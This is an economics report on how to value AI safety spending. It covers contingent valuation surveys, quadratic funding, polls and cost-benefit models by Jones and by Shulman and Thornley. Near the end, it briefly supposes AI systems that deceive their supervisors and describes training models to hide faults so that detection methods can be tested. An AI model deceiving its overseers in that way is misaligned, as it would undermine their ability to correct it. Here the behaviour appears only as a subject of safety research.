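Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. A well-known example came after the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. Most Americans would never visit that coast, but many cared about the damage. In 1991, Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the State of Alaska, interviewed 1,043 people across the country to estimate how much the damage mattered to them in dollars.

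Interviewers used maps and photographs to explain the damage, then described a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. Each household would pay for the programme through a one-off tax. The interviewers then asked each person to vote on it at one of four prices, which were $10, $30, $60 and $120. About two thirds voted yes at $10 and about a third at $120. The median household would have paid roughly $31, and multiplying that by about 91 million households gave $2.8 billion. The aggregate test calls for the mean, which was higher, but the researchers used the median because they wanted a cautious figure.

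A more recent poll shows how researchers get from votes to an average. EPIC (2025), an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that 38% of Americans would pay a carbon fee of $1 a month, about 30% would pay $20, and about 20% would pay $100. The 20% who accept $100 value the policy at $100 or more. Another 10% value it at $20 or more, and another 8% at $1 or more. So the average is at least

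0.20 × $100 + 0.10 × $20 + 0.08 × $1 = $22.08 a month,

if nobody would pay to prevent the fee. The policy fails the majority test at $1, yet it would pass the aggregate test at a cost of $20 per person. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the fifth of respondents who accept $100. If half of them would really pay only $20, the average drops to about $14 and the policy fails.

### The NOAA panel

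The *Exxon Valdez* study raised the question of whether a court should make a company pay damages on the strength of a survey. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency that had to write the rules, asked a panel of experts led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel concluded that a good enough survey could give a court a starting point. Among other things, it recommended that researchers should:

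- interview a random sample of the population, preferably face to face;
- ask what people would pay to prevent a future loss, rather than what compensation they would want for it;
- ask for a yes-or-no vote on a stated tax, and let people decline to vote;
- remind people that the tax would leave them less to spend on other things, and tell them about alternatives to the good;
- ask why people voted as they did, and check that they understood and believed the description;
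- show that people would pay more for a larger amount of the good;
- choose the option that gives the lower value when in doubt.

These rules make surveys expensive. Johnston notes that a yes-or-no format needs a large sample because each answer provides little information. The format also has a bias called anchoring. Someone who has no idea what clean water or safer AI is worth may take the stated tax as a hint about what a reasonable person would pay.

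### Insensitivity to scale

An experiment on birds led the panel to ask for evidence that payments rise with the amount of the good. William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating waterfowl were drowning in ponds of waste oil, and asked what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people in the third group said they would pay a tenth more than those in the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

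The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that this happens because people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on the feeling it gives them. On this view, the $80 measures sympathy, or the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and barely depends on the number of birds.

Defenders of contingent valuation blame the questionnaire. It also gave the share of all the birds that the nets would save, which ranged only from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so all three programmes may have seemed small. The researchers recruited respondents in shopping centres and asked them to name a figure instead of voting on a tax, both of which the NOAA panel later advised against. Exxon had also paid for the research. But other surveys have produced similar results. In 1999 James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys about small health risks and found that the amounts people said they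 would pay seldom rose in proportion to the reduction in risk, although economic theory says they should when the risks are tiny.

This is a serious problem for valuing AI safety research, because any single programme can reduce the risk of a catastrophe only slightly. Suppose people say they would pay £20 a year for a programme that lowers the annual risk by one in a thousand, and also £20 for one that lowers it by one in a million. The first answer implies a value for a given reduction in risk that is a thousandth of the value implied by the second. Such a survey would show that people worry about AI, but an official could not use it to choose between the two programmes.

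### Hausman against Carson

In 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published opposing articles on contingent valuation by Jerry Hausman and by Carson. Carson had led the Alaskan study, and Hausman had edited a volume of critical papers from an Exxon-sponsored conference.

Hausman made three main objections. People overstate what they would pay when the payment is imaginary. They demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the gap is much larger than economic theory can easily explain. Their answers also change too little with the amount being offered. He wanted a stricter check than the NOAA panel had asked for. If someone would pay 30 to save one lake and, having paid that, another 20 to save a second, she should be willing to pay 50 for both together. Hausman argued that answers usually fail this check because people have no settled value for such things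 and make one up during the interview. He thought it better to have no number and leave the decision to legislators and regulators advised by experts.

Carson replied that the failures come mostly from poor surveys. He said that in most studies that tested for it, people were willing to pay more for a larger amount of the good. People exaggerate most when asked about voluntary donations, because they can promise one to encourage a fundraiser and then not pay. They exaggerate less when they believe that the survey will influence a decision and that the tax would be compulsory. He added that officials who have no estimate of a good's value tend to treat it as worth nothing.

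Carson's best evidence came from goods that researchers can value both from people's behaviour and by survey. For example, they can estimate what a lake is worth to anglers from how far the anglers drive to fish there, or they can ask them. In a 1996 review of 616 comparisons between the two methods, Carson and his colleagues found that the survey values averaged 0.89 times the values from behaviour. This supports using surveys to value fishing trips, which people know from experience and pay for themselves. It offers much less support for a survey about human extinction, which nobody has experienced and for which there is no comparable behaviour to measure. Hausman's suspicion that people would invent their answers is therefore harder to dismiss for AI safety than for recreation.

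### When concern for others counts a benefit twice

The amount people say they would pay may include something for the sake of others. In the earlier example, a safety project costs 100 and is worth 40 each to Bob and Sally for their own protection, so together they lose 20. Each would also pay 15 to protect the other. Adding those extra sums counts a benefit twice unless Bob and Sally care about each other's safety regardless of the tax.

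Suppose instead that each cares about the other's net gain, the benefit minus the tax, and gives it 0.375 times as much weight as his or her own. Their combined loss then grows from 20 to 20 × 1.375 = 27.5. With *n* people who all give the same weight *a* to one another's net gains, the total is

(1 + *a*(*n* − 1)) × (sum of everyone's own net gains).

The first factor is positive, so this kind of concern makes a good project look better and a bad one look worse, but it never changes whether a project is good or bad.

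Researchers can help separate the two kinds of concern by making it clear in a survey that everyone would pay the tax. There is some evidence that people take the cost to others into account. Johnston describes experiments by Messer and colleagues in which participants knew what a project was worth to one another. Some who valued it highly bid less than it was worth to them, to avoid forcing a loss on the others, and some who valued it little bid more so that the others could gain. Their bids already included concern for other people's net gains, so it would have been a mistake to read them as purely private values.

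### The Clarke tax

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that removes people's reason to lie about what a public good is worth to them. Each person reports a net value, which is what the good is worth to her minus her share of the cost. If these values add up to more than zero, the government supplies the good. Anyone whose report changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the net loss she imposes on everyone else.

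In the earlier example, the radio station costs 150, Bob and Sally would pay 75 each, and the station is worth 51 to Bob and 100 to Sally. They report their net benefits, which are −24 for Bob and +25 for Sally. The total is +1, so the government builds the station. Without Sally's report, the total would have been −24 and the government would not have built it, so she pays a Clarke tax of 24. She is still better off by 1 after paying her share and the tax. Bob pays no Clarke tax because the government would have built the station without his report.

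Neither of them can do better by lying. If Sally reports +1,000, she still pays 24, because her tax depends on Bob's report, not hers. If she reports +10, there is no station and she loses her gain of 1. If Bob reports −30, he stops the station and avoids a loss of 24, but he pays a tax of 25, the amount Sally loses without the station.

The method does not compensate Bob, who ends up 24 worse off. The government can't give him Sally's 24 either, because he would then gain by exaggerating his loss. If he reported −24.9, the station would still go ahead and he would collect 24.9. The money has to leave the group, so it is wasted from the group's point of view.

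People can also manipulate the Clarke tax by coordinating. Suppose Sally and Tom would each gain 5 from a project and Bob would lose 24. The total is −14, so the project should fail. But if Sally and Tom both report +100, the project passes, and neither pays any tax because it would still pass if either one's report were removed. In a country of millions, hardly anyone's report would decide the result even without collusion, so people would owe almost nothing but would also have little reason to work out an accurate answer.

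### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in a paper published in 2019. It gets information from real donations instead of reports. People give what they like to a project, and a central fund adds to their gifts. If the donations are *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the project receives

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

If one person gives a project 100, the fund adds nothing. If 100 people give 1 each, the project receives 100² = 10,000, of which the fund supplies 9,900. The formula therefore favors projects with many supporters, where free-riding does the most harm.

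It can also lead to the efficient amount of a public good. Suppose Bob gives the station £4 and Sally gives £9. The station receives (√4 + √9)² = £25, so the fund adds £12. If Bob gives one more penny, the total rises by about 2.5 pence, so he stops giving when an extra penny for the station is worth 0.4 pence to him. If Sally gives one more penny, the total rises by about 1.67 pence, so she stops when an extra penny is worth 0.6 pence to her. The two values add up to one penny, which is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount. This assumes that both donors understand the formula, care only about their own benefit, and ignore the taxes that pay for the matching fund.

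The same formula can reward fraud. If a donor splits a gift of 100 equally among a hundred false names, the project receives 10,000, and she makes a large profit if she controls it. Real people can also exploit the formula by agreeing to donate to one another's projects.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers of the most powerful models pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disaster. In return, the government would cover their liability for catastrophes too large for private insurers. Developers and research institutions would propose safety research projects, developers would donate to those they found useful, and the government would use the fees to top up the donations.

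In the earlier example, a programme costing 200 million would save each of five developers 60 million. Under quadratic funding, each needs to give only 8 million, because (5 × √8)² = 200. If one refuses, the other four raise only 128 million and the programme fails, so none of them can free-ride. But a single developer could act through four front organisations, pay all five contributions itself, and get a 200 million programme for 40 million. It would gain 20 million even if the research were worth nothing to anyone else. Trout says the scheme would need defences against both false names and private deals between contributors. False names should be easier to detect among a few large companies than among thousands of anonymous donors, but a few companies can also make private deals more easily.

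A developer's donation shows what the research is worth to the developer, not to the public. Trout argues that the fees would bring these two values into line, since research that reduces the danger to the public would also reduce the developer's fee. That works only if the fees reflect the real risks. To estimate those risks, he would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, honest answers earn the most if most of the others are honest too. Developers would still gain from understating the risks, so he suggests leaving out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. He accepts that both mechanisms need more testing.

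### What the polls on AI safety asked

None of the recent polls below included a question on whether people would pay a stated amount for AI safety. The closest question came from the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for caution on AI. AIPI (2025) asked whether people supported giving the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) a permanent basis in law. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked about federal funding, but for AI research in general. Gallup asked about safety rules, as did AIPI in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

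| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result | Cost shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, January 2025 | 1,228 Americans, online | Support or oppose authorising the institute through legislation | 56% support, 12% oppose, 32% not sure | None |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 2,519 US adults, online | Agree or disagree: "I support… federal funding for research that involves artificial intelligence" | 46.5% agree, 32.2% disagree, 21.3% neither | None |
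| Gallup | Representative sample of US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first | 80% keep rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure | Slower development, but no money |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% required, 22% voluntary | None |

The wording of the first question probably raised support. AIPI told respondents that the institute aimed to maximise AI's benefits while reducing harm to national security, public safety and individual rights. The next question left out that description and listed things a bill would pay for, including testing facilities, prizes and datasets. Support fell to 47%, although the question still mentioned no cost. In the same poll, AIPI told respondents that the institute's parent agency was "strapped for federal funding" and asked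 about a foundation that could accept private and philanthropic money for the agency. Only 43% were in favour, and 39% were not sure.

People's answers change when a question even hints at cost. Eom and colleagues found that 61.2% of Americans supported research involving AI, but support was about 15 percentage points lower when the statement specified federal funding. They did not ask separately about safety research, so people who wanted the government to fund faster chips and people who wanted it to fund safeguards could both have agreed.

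Support also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the 2026 poll, AIPI found that 57% of voters would ban local data centres, but only 38% would when the question also gave the option of setting standards for them. A poll that asks about AI safety research without mentioning other uses of the money may likewise overstate how much people prefer it to those uses.

Many people also know little about what they are approving. According to Minderoo (2026), an Australian foundation, only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. In Britain, ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a YouGov poll for the campaign group in which 74% favoured turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator. That question was about the institute's powers, and people can want a stricter regulator without wanting to pay for more research.

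Approval measured without a price cannot be compared with a budget, because 56% approval is consistent with an average value of one penny or of £1,000 a year. It can still show which of two policies people prefer, or that few people object to a programme in principle. Opposition matters because the aggregate test subtracts what opponents would pay to stop the programme. Only 12% opposed authorising the American institute, although the poll did not measure how strongly they felt.

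### Putting a price on lower AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking people whether they would pay a stated sum to lower the risk from AI. Economists have calculated figures instead. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones estimates that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. He bases this on the value of a statistical life, the sum used in policy to value small reductions in the risk of death. Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and find that people would give up 70% or more of their yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction. Both estimates depend on the economists' assumptions about people's attitudes to death.

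A survey could use a choice experiment, in which people choose between packages that differ in several ways. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used such an experiment in seven countries and found that people preferred AI rules that favoured safety over innovation. If a researcher includes a tax as one of the features that vary, they can work out from people's choices how much they would pay for each of the others. Someone who prefers independent testing with a £10 tax to no testing and no tax must value the testing at £10 or more.

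Describing the good would be the hardest part. Carson could tell people that escort ships would prevent one large oil spill in ten years, but nobody knows how much a £10 million grant for alignment research would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers could avoid guessing by telling different groups of respondents to assume different reductions and asking each group to vote on several levels of tax. If people would pay clearly more for larger reductions, the survey would give a value for each one, and experts could separately estimate which reduction a particular programme would probably achieve. The survey could not value any particular grant if people would pay the same for every reduction, as in the bird problem.

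## Do the benefits of AI safety spending exceed its costs?

When economists have no survey of what people would pay to reduce the risk from AI, they estimate the benefit from what people pay to avoid other dangers. They multiply the number of people at risk by the amount a programme lowers each person's risk of death, and then by the value of a statistical life.

### The value of a statistical life

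If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. People make such trades whenever they decide whether a safer car is worth the extra price.

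Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies mainly on surveys. In 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

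### When winners outweigh losers

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Cost-benefit analysis uses the looser Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers.

Suppose a programme costs $600 per person and lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. The richer half of the population would pay up to $1,800 each for that, and the poorer half up to $200 each. If everyone pays the same tax, each richer person gains $1,200 and each poorer person loses $400. The programme passes the Kaldor-Hicks test but is not a Pareto improvement. It would be one if the richer half paid $1,080 each and the poorer half $120, which would raise the same amount.

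Official calculations can hide such a loss. American agencies use the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor people. If that value is $10 million, an analyst would credit each poorer person with a benefit of $1,000 and record a net gain of $400, even though she would rather have kept her money. Valuing everyone's safety equally has a good moral justification, but the calculated benefit then doesn't measure what she would agree to pay.

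In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor used the example of Britain repealing its tariffs on grain. The repeal hurt landowners and helped almost everyone else. Kaldor thought economists could show that the total gain was large enough to compensate the landowners, but that whether to compensate them was a political question. The calculations below likewise compare only total benefits and costs, and don't address whether anyone should be compensated.

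### Jones's model

Charles Jones asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* how much consumption people should give up to make extinction less likely. In his model, a typical person divides her income *y* between consumption and an amount *x* that goes towards lowering the risk. The catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. She chooses *x* to maximise

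*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*,

where *u* is her satisfaction from consumption now, δ(*x*) is the risk that remains after the spending, *V* is her satisfaction from the rest of her life, and β discounts the future slightly. She keeps spending until one more dollar would buy only a dollar's worth of safety. If *s* is the share of income she spends, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

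Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01, in which case 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 a year gives about 180, so

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Only the last of these three numbers is based on much data. In his July 2025 slides, Jones gets the same 1.8% with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, but a month later he went back to his original values for both. Using the lower effectiveness and the lower risk would give 0.18%.

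In the full version of the model, spending becomes less effective as it grows. The baseline risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, which would bring the risk down to 0.75%. Jones then finds the best share of GDP to spend in each year of the period:

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
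| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and the fraction of a year's income that people would pay to eliminate the removable risk (0.6). He gets the last number by multiplying the removable risk, 0.5%, by the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life at the end of the period, about 120 years of consumption after discounting. The product of the three numbers is 3, well above the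 threshold of 1 for spending anything. If either the removable risk or the share removed were a fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% across the runs, and it was zero in about a third of them.

Jones's later slides, from August 2025, use the same baseline and report the same average. In the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he still holds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, though he now places the risk over "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls it "easy to justify" spending a smaller sum on safety, a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion.

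### Ten years of spending

The annual percentages in the working paper are inconsistent with its assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 comes to about $8,800 a year, or $88,000 over ten years. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, the reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, much less than the $88,000 it costs.

The mismatch seems to arise because Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but only one year when he works out what the person gives up. If she pays for all ten years, the test for zero spending no longer depends on the number of years, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Without his approximations the figure is closer to 0.4, which means her first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount in the baseline case would be zero instead of 15.8%. Halving the risk would make spending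 look even worse. Counting one future generation triples the value at stake and brings the return on the first dollar to about $1.25.

The simpler calculation still holds if the 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, paid once. That is $1,000 per person, or $340 billion nationally. Spread over ten years, it comes to $34 billion a year.

This correction doesn't show that safety spending is wasteful. The baseline case assumes that spending a year's national income would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, and nobody knows whether that is close to correct. If some projects cost a few million dollars and reduce risk far more per dollar, they could be worth funding even though spending 15.8% of GDP would not be.

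### All mitigation, not a research budget

Jones's figures cover everything a society might give up to lower the risk. In his comparison with Covid-19, he says that the United States "spent" about 4% of GDP on a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, but most of that was economic activity that people gave up, not money paid to scientists. His list of possible measures for AI includes slowing development and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research.

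Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, presents Jones's work as a question of how much money to move from the AI race into safety research, and gives the answer as more than $310 billion a year. The six largest private funders of AI safety expected to give about $1.75 billion in 2026. Safety research could not absorb a budget more than a hundred times that size without many more researchers.

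Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically. If he is right, most of what society gives up for safety would be benefits of AI that are delayed or lost. A finding that society should give up $100 billion for safety would then be little help in deciding whether the next $10 million research grant is worth making.

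The two kinds of spending are also hard to separate. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones's model omits this effect because it assumes that AI makes people richer at the same rate regardless of safety spending.

### What asteroid defence implies

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest much more in reducing the danger from AI, but doubts that governments value each life at $10 million when a threat affects everyone. She looks at US spending on protection from asteroids, which could also destroy a city or a civilisation.

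She estimates that, without any defence, an asteroid would have a 2.4 in a million chance each year of killing all or much of the population of the United States. She guesses that American efforts since 2015, including a successful test in which a spacecraft changed an asteroid's path, have halved that risk. Over ten years, the reduction is 12 in a million, or about 4,080 deaths avoided on average in a population of 340 million. The programme cost $3 billion on a generous estimate, so the government paid roughly $0.75 million per death avoided, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses as the value of a life ten years from now.

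This calculation shows what the government paid, which may be much less than Americans would have been willing to pay, just as someone who buys a loaf of bread for $3 might have been willing to pay $10. It shows the most a government would pay only if the government could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to. Chevalier assumes such constant returns for the sake of the calculation, and says that relaxing the assumption would raise the implied value of a life.

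Low spending can also be a mistake. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters struggle to judge whether spending is adequate when the probabilities are tiny, and that this would be harder still for AI, where the probability itself is a matter of opinion. Free-riding between countries may also keep spending down. If so, the asteroid budget is an example of the underfunding that governments are supposed to correct, and using it to set the value of a life would build that error into the calculation.

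Her comparison still helps predict government spending, because a government that has never paid $10 million per life to prevent a global disaster may not do so for AI.

### Disputed risks and unknown effects

To support his risk estimate, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari lists several reasons for caution, including overconfidence and the way questions are framed. He also quotes critics of the survey. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, said that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the work part of a well-funded panic campaign.

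Jones's baseline risk of 1% isn't necessarily cautious just because it is far below the researchers' estimates, since the evidence is so poor. In his own model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1%, and no record of past catastrophes can show which figure is closer to the truth. Lashkari raises the possibility of planning for the worst plausible case instead of an average one. That favours more spending if we are uncertain how large the danger is, but less if we are uncertain whether the spending works.

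Doubt about effectiveness is the more serious problem for research. Jones himself asks in his July slides what evidence there is that mitigation spending works. A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's forum post asked the same question and feared that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, noting that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of having made it worse.

Jones's model assumes that spending never raises the risk. Allowing for harm can reverse the result. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of everyone's death by 1 in a million, and a 40% chance of raising it by 1 in 2 million. On average it lowers the risk by 1 in 2.5 million, which is worth about $1.4 billion to 340 million people at $10 million a life. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the average reduction is only 1 in 5 million, worth about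 $0.7 billion, which is less than the programme costs.

### From small risks to everyone's death

People's choices about jobs and smoke alarms involve risks of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies the value of life implied by those choices to a risk a hundred times as large. This scaling has to fail at some point, because a worker who wants an extra $1,000 to take a 1 in 10,000 risk could not pay $10 million to escape certain death. Even for a 1% risk, the same rate implies that she would pay $100,000, which is more than the average annual income. The problem largely disappears for a single programme that lowers the risk by one in a million, since the payment is only $10.

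Chevalier and Lashkari both raise the harder question of whether the death of everyone is as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Someone who buys a safer car protects her own life in a world that would carry on without her. Extinction would also take her children and end everything she hoped would outlast her, so she might pay much more to prevent it. But Chevalier mentions that people might instead regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, and that some philosophers doubt it would be bad at all.

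Adding up individual deaths counts only people's concern for their own survival, which is the easiest part of the benefit to defend. It leaves out future generations and disasters that kill nobody, such as a few people using AI to take permanent control of a country.

### Large but limited spending

Shulman and Thornley use the same kind of calculation to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

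The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion is at least 5 in 9. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At the lowest official value of $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole cost comes at the start of the decade and the whole benefit at the end, and discount the benefit at 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, of which they attribute about 80% to people already alive.

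These choices are cautious except for the most important one, the 0.1 points, which is a judgement. They explain it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. At their other values, the package needs about 0.06 points to break even, so the claim leaves little room for error.

The result also does not apply directly to AI research. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the money goes to pandemic defence. The package's benefits could exceed its costs even if the AI spending had no effect. Using the same values, $10 billion of AI spending would have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to justify its cost on its own.

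Shulman and Thornley's argument also limits how much a government should spend. A government that gave enormous weight to people who might live in the future would accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject such a government, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it counts what living people would pay. By their figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries could reasonably share the cost.

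They add that spending beyond this limit would achieve relatively little, because safeguards overlap. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If early detection has already halved the chance that an escape ends in disaster, the same laboratories reduce the total risk by only 0.25 points for the same money.

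Their package costs $40 billion a year, about 0.13% of American GDP. That is much more than current spending on AI safety but far less than Jones's 15.8%.

### The cost of raising taxes

The benefits also have to cover the damage that taxes do by discouraging work. Suppose a nurse would work an extra shift for anything over $100, and the shift is worth $120 to the hospital. She would work it if the tax were 10%, because she would keep $108, but not if it were 20%, because she would keep only $96. At the higher rate, the government collects nothing from that shift and the $20 gain is lost.

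In guidance issued in 1992, the American budget office put this extra loss at 25 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the full cost of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package is $500 billion. That is still below its estimated benefit of $646 billion, but close to the share of the benefit that goes to people now alive.

The loss per dollar rises with the tax rate. As a rule of thumb, doubling a tax quadruples the total loss. A research programme of a few billion dollars would hardly change tax rates, so 25 cents may be a fair estimate of the loss per dollar. Raising another 15.8% of GDP would nearly double American federal taxes, and the loss per dollar would be much greater.

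A tax on a dangerous activity may be cheaper than other taxes, because discouraging the activity is part of the benefit. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that developers use to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. But this tax would also discourage harmless uses of the same chips. If the government instead pays for research by cutting another programme, the cost is whatever that programme would have achieved.

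### The break-even case

When nobody knows how effective a programme will be, an analyst can work backwards and ask how effective it would need to be. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total. A programme that costs $1 billion therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk of everyone's death by

$1 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 3.4 million.

That is the same as preventing 100 deaths on average. If the risk is 1% to begin with, the programme has to bring it down only to about 0.99997%. Less favourable assumptions make the requirement stricter:

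| Assumptions | Cut in risk needed to justify $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $10 million a life | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Raising taxes adds 25% to the cost | 1 in 2.7 million |
| The benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 7% a year | 1 in 1.7 million |
| $0.75 million a life, as Chevalier infers | 1 in 255,000 |
| The last three together | 1 in 104,000 |

The risk reductions these tests require are small, but even a serious programme might not cut the risk by one part in 100,000. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $1 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 5.5 million, which is too little to pass even the easiest test in the table.

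Nobody can measure a fall of 1 in 3.4 million in the chance of an event that has never happened and can happen only once. Intuition doesn't help either, because 1 in 3 million and 1 in 300 million both seem negligible.

Averaging experts' estimates doesn't solve this. Suppose three experts estimate that a $1 billion programme would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. The average is about 1 in 300,000, almost entirely because of the first estimate. The programme therefore passes easily, even though it would fail on either of the other two estimates.

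The low bar also fails to distinguish between proposals. A $1 million project needs to lower the risk by only 1 in 3.4 billion, and almost anyone with a plausible story about extinction can claim that much. The supporters of a thousand programmes at $1 billion each could all claim to pass, and the government would have no way to tell which programmes deserved the money. The break-even calculation mainly shows that a small chance of success is no reason to reject a proposal, but it gives almost no reason to accept one.

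### Evidence that would help

A funder can learn more by breaking the claimed benefit into steps. Suppose a grant would pay for a method of detecting AI systems that deceive their supervisors. An analyst might estimate the following:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Risk of a catastrophe caused by such deception | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the research produces a working method | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that nobody else would have produced it in time | 1 in 2 |
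| Share of the danger that comes from developers who would use it | 1 in 5 |
| Share of that danger the method would remove | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying these figures gives a 1-in-a-million reduction in risk, worth about $3.4 billion at $10 million a life. This estimate is only as reliable as the least certain figure. If the first figure were 1 in 100,000 instead, the benefit would fall to $34 million. But only the first figure depends entirely on judging an unprecedented event, and a funder can gather evidence on the others.

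To test a method for finding faults in AI models, researchers can train a model to hide a known fault and see how often testers who don't know what the fault is find it with the method. A separate team can repeat the work on other models. Funders can use past grants to estimate how often this kind of research produces anything that works. Records of which earlier methods developers adopted, and how quickly, would help them estimate whether developers would use a new one. Bad test results would be a strong reason to stop funding the method, but good results would not prove that it prevents catastrophes, since a dangerous system may behave differently from one that researchers built for practice.

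Another approach is to count the benefits of preventing disasters that are common enough for their frequency to be estimated. Shulman and Thornley do this for pandemics, so their argument doesn't depend on a guess about a disease that kills billions. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size seem to occur about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost.

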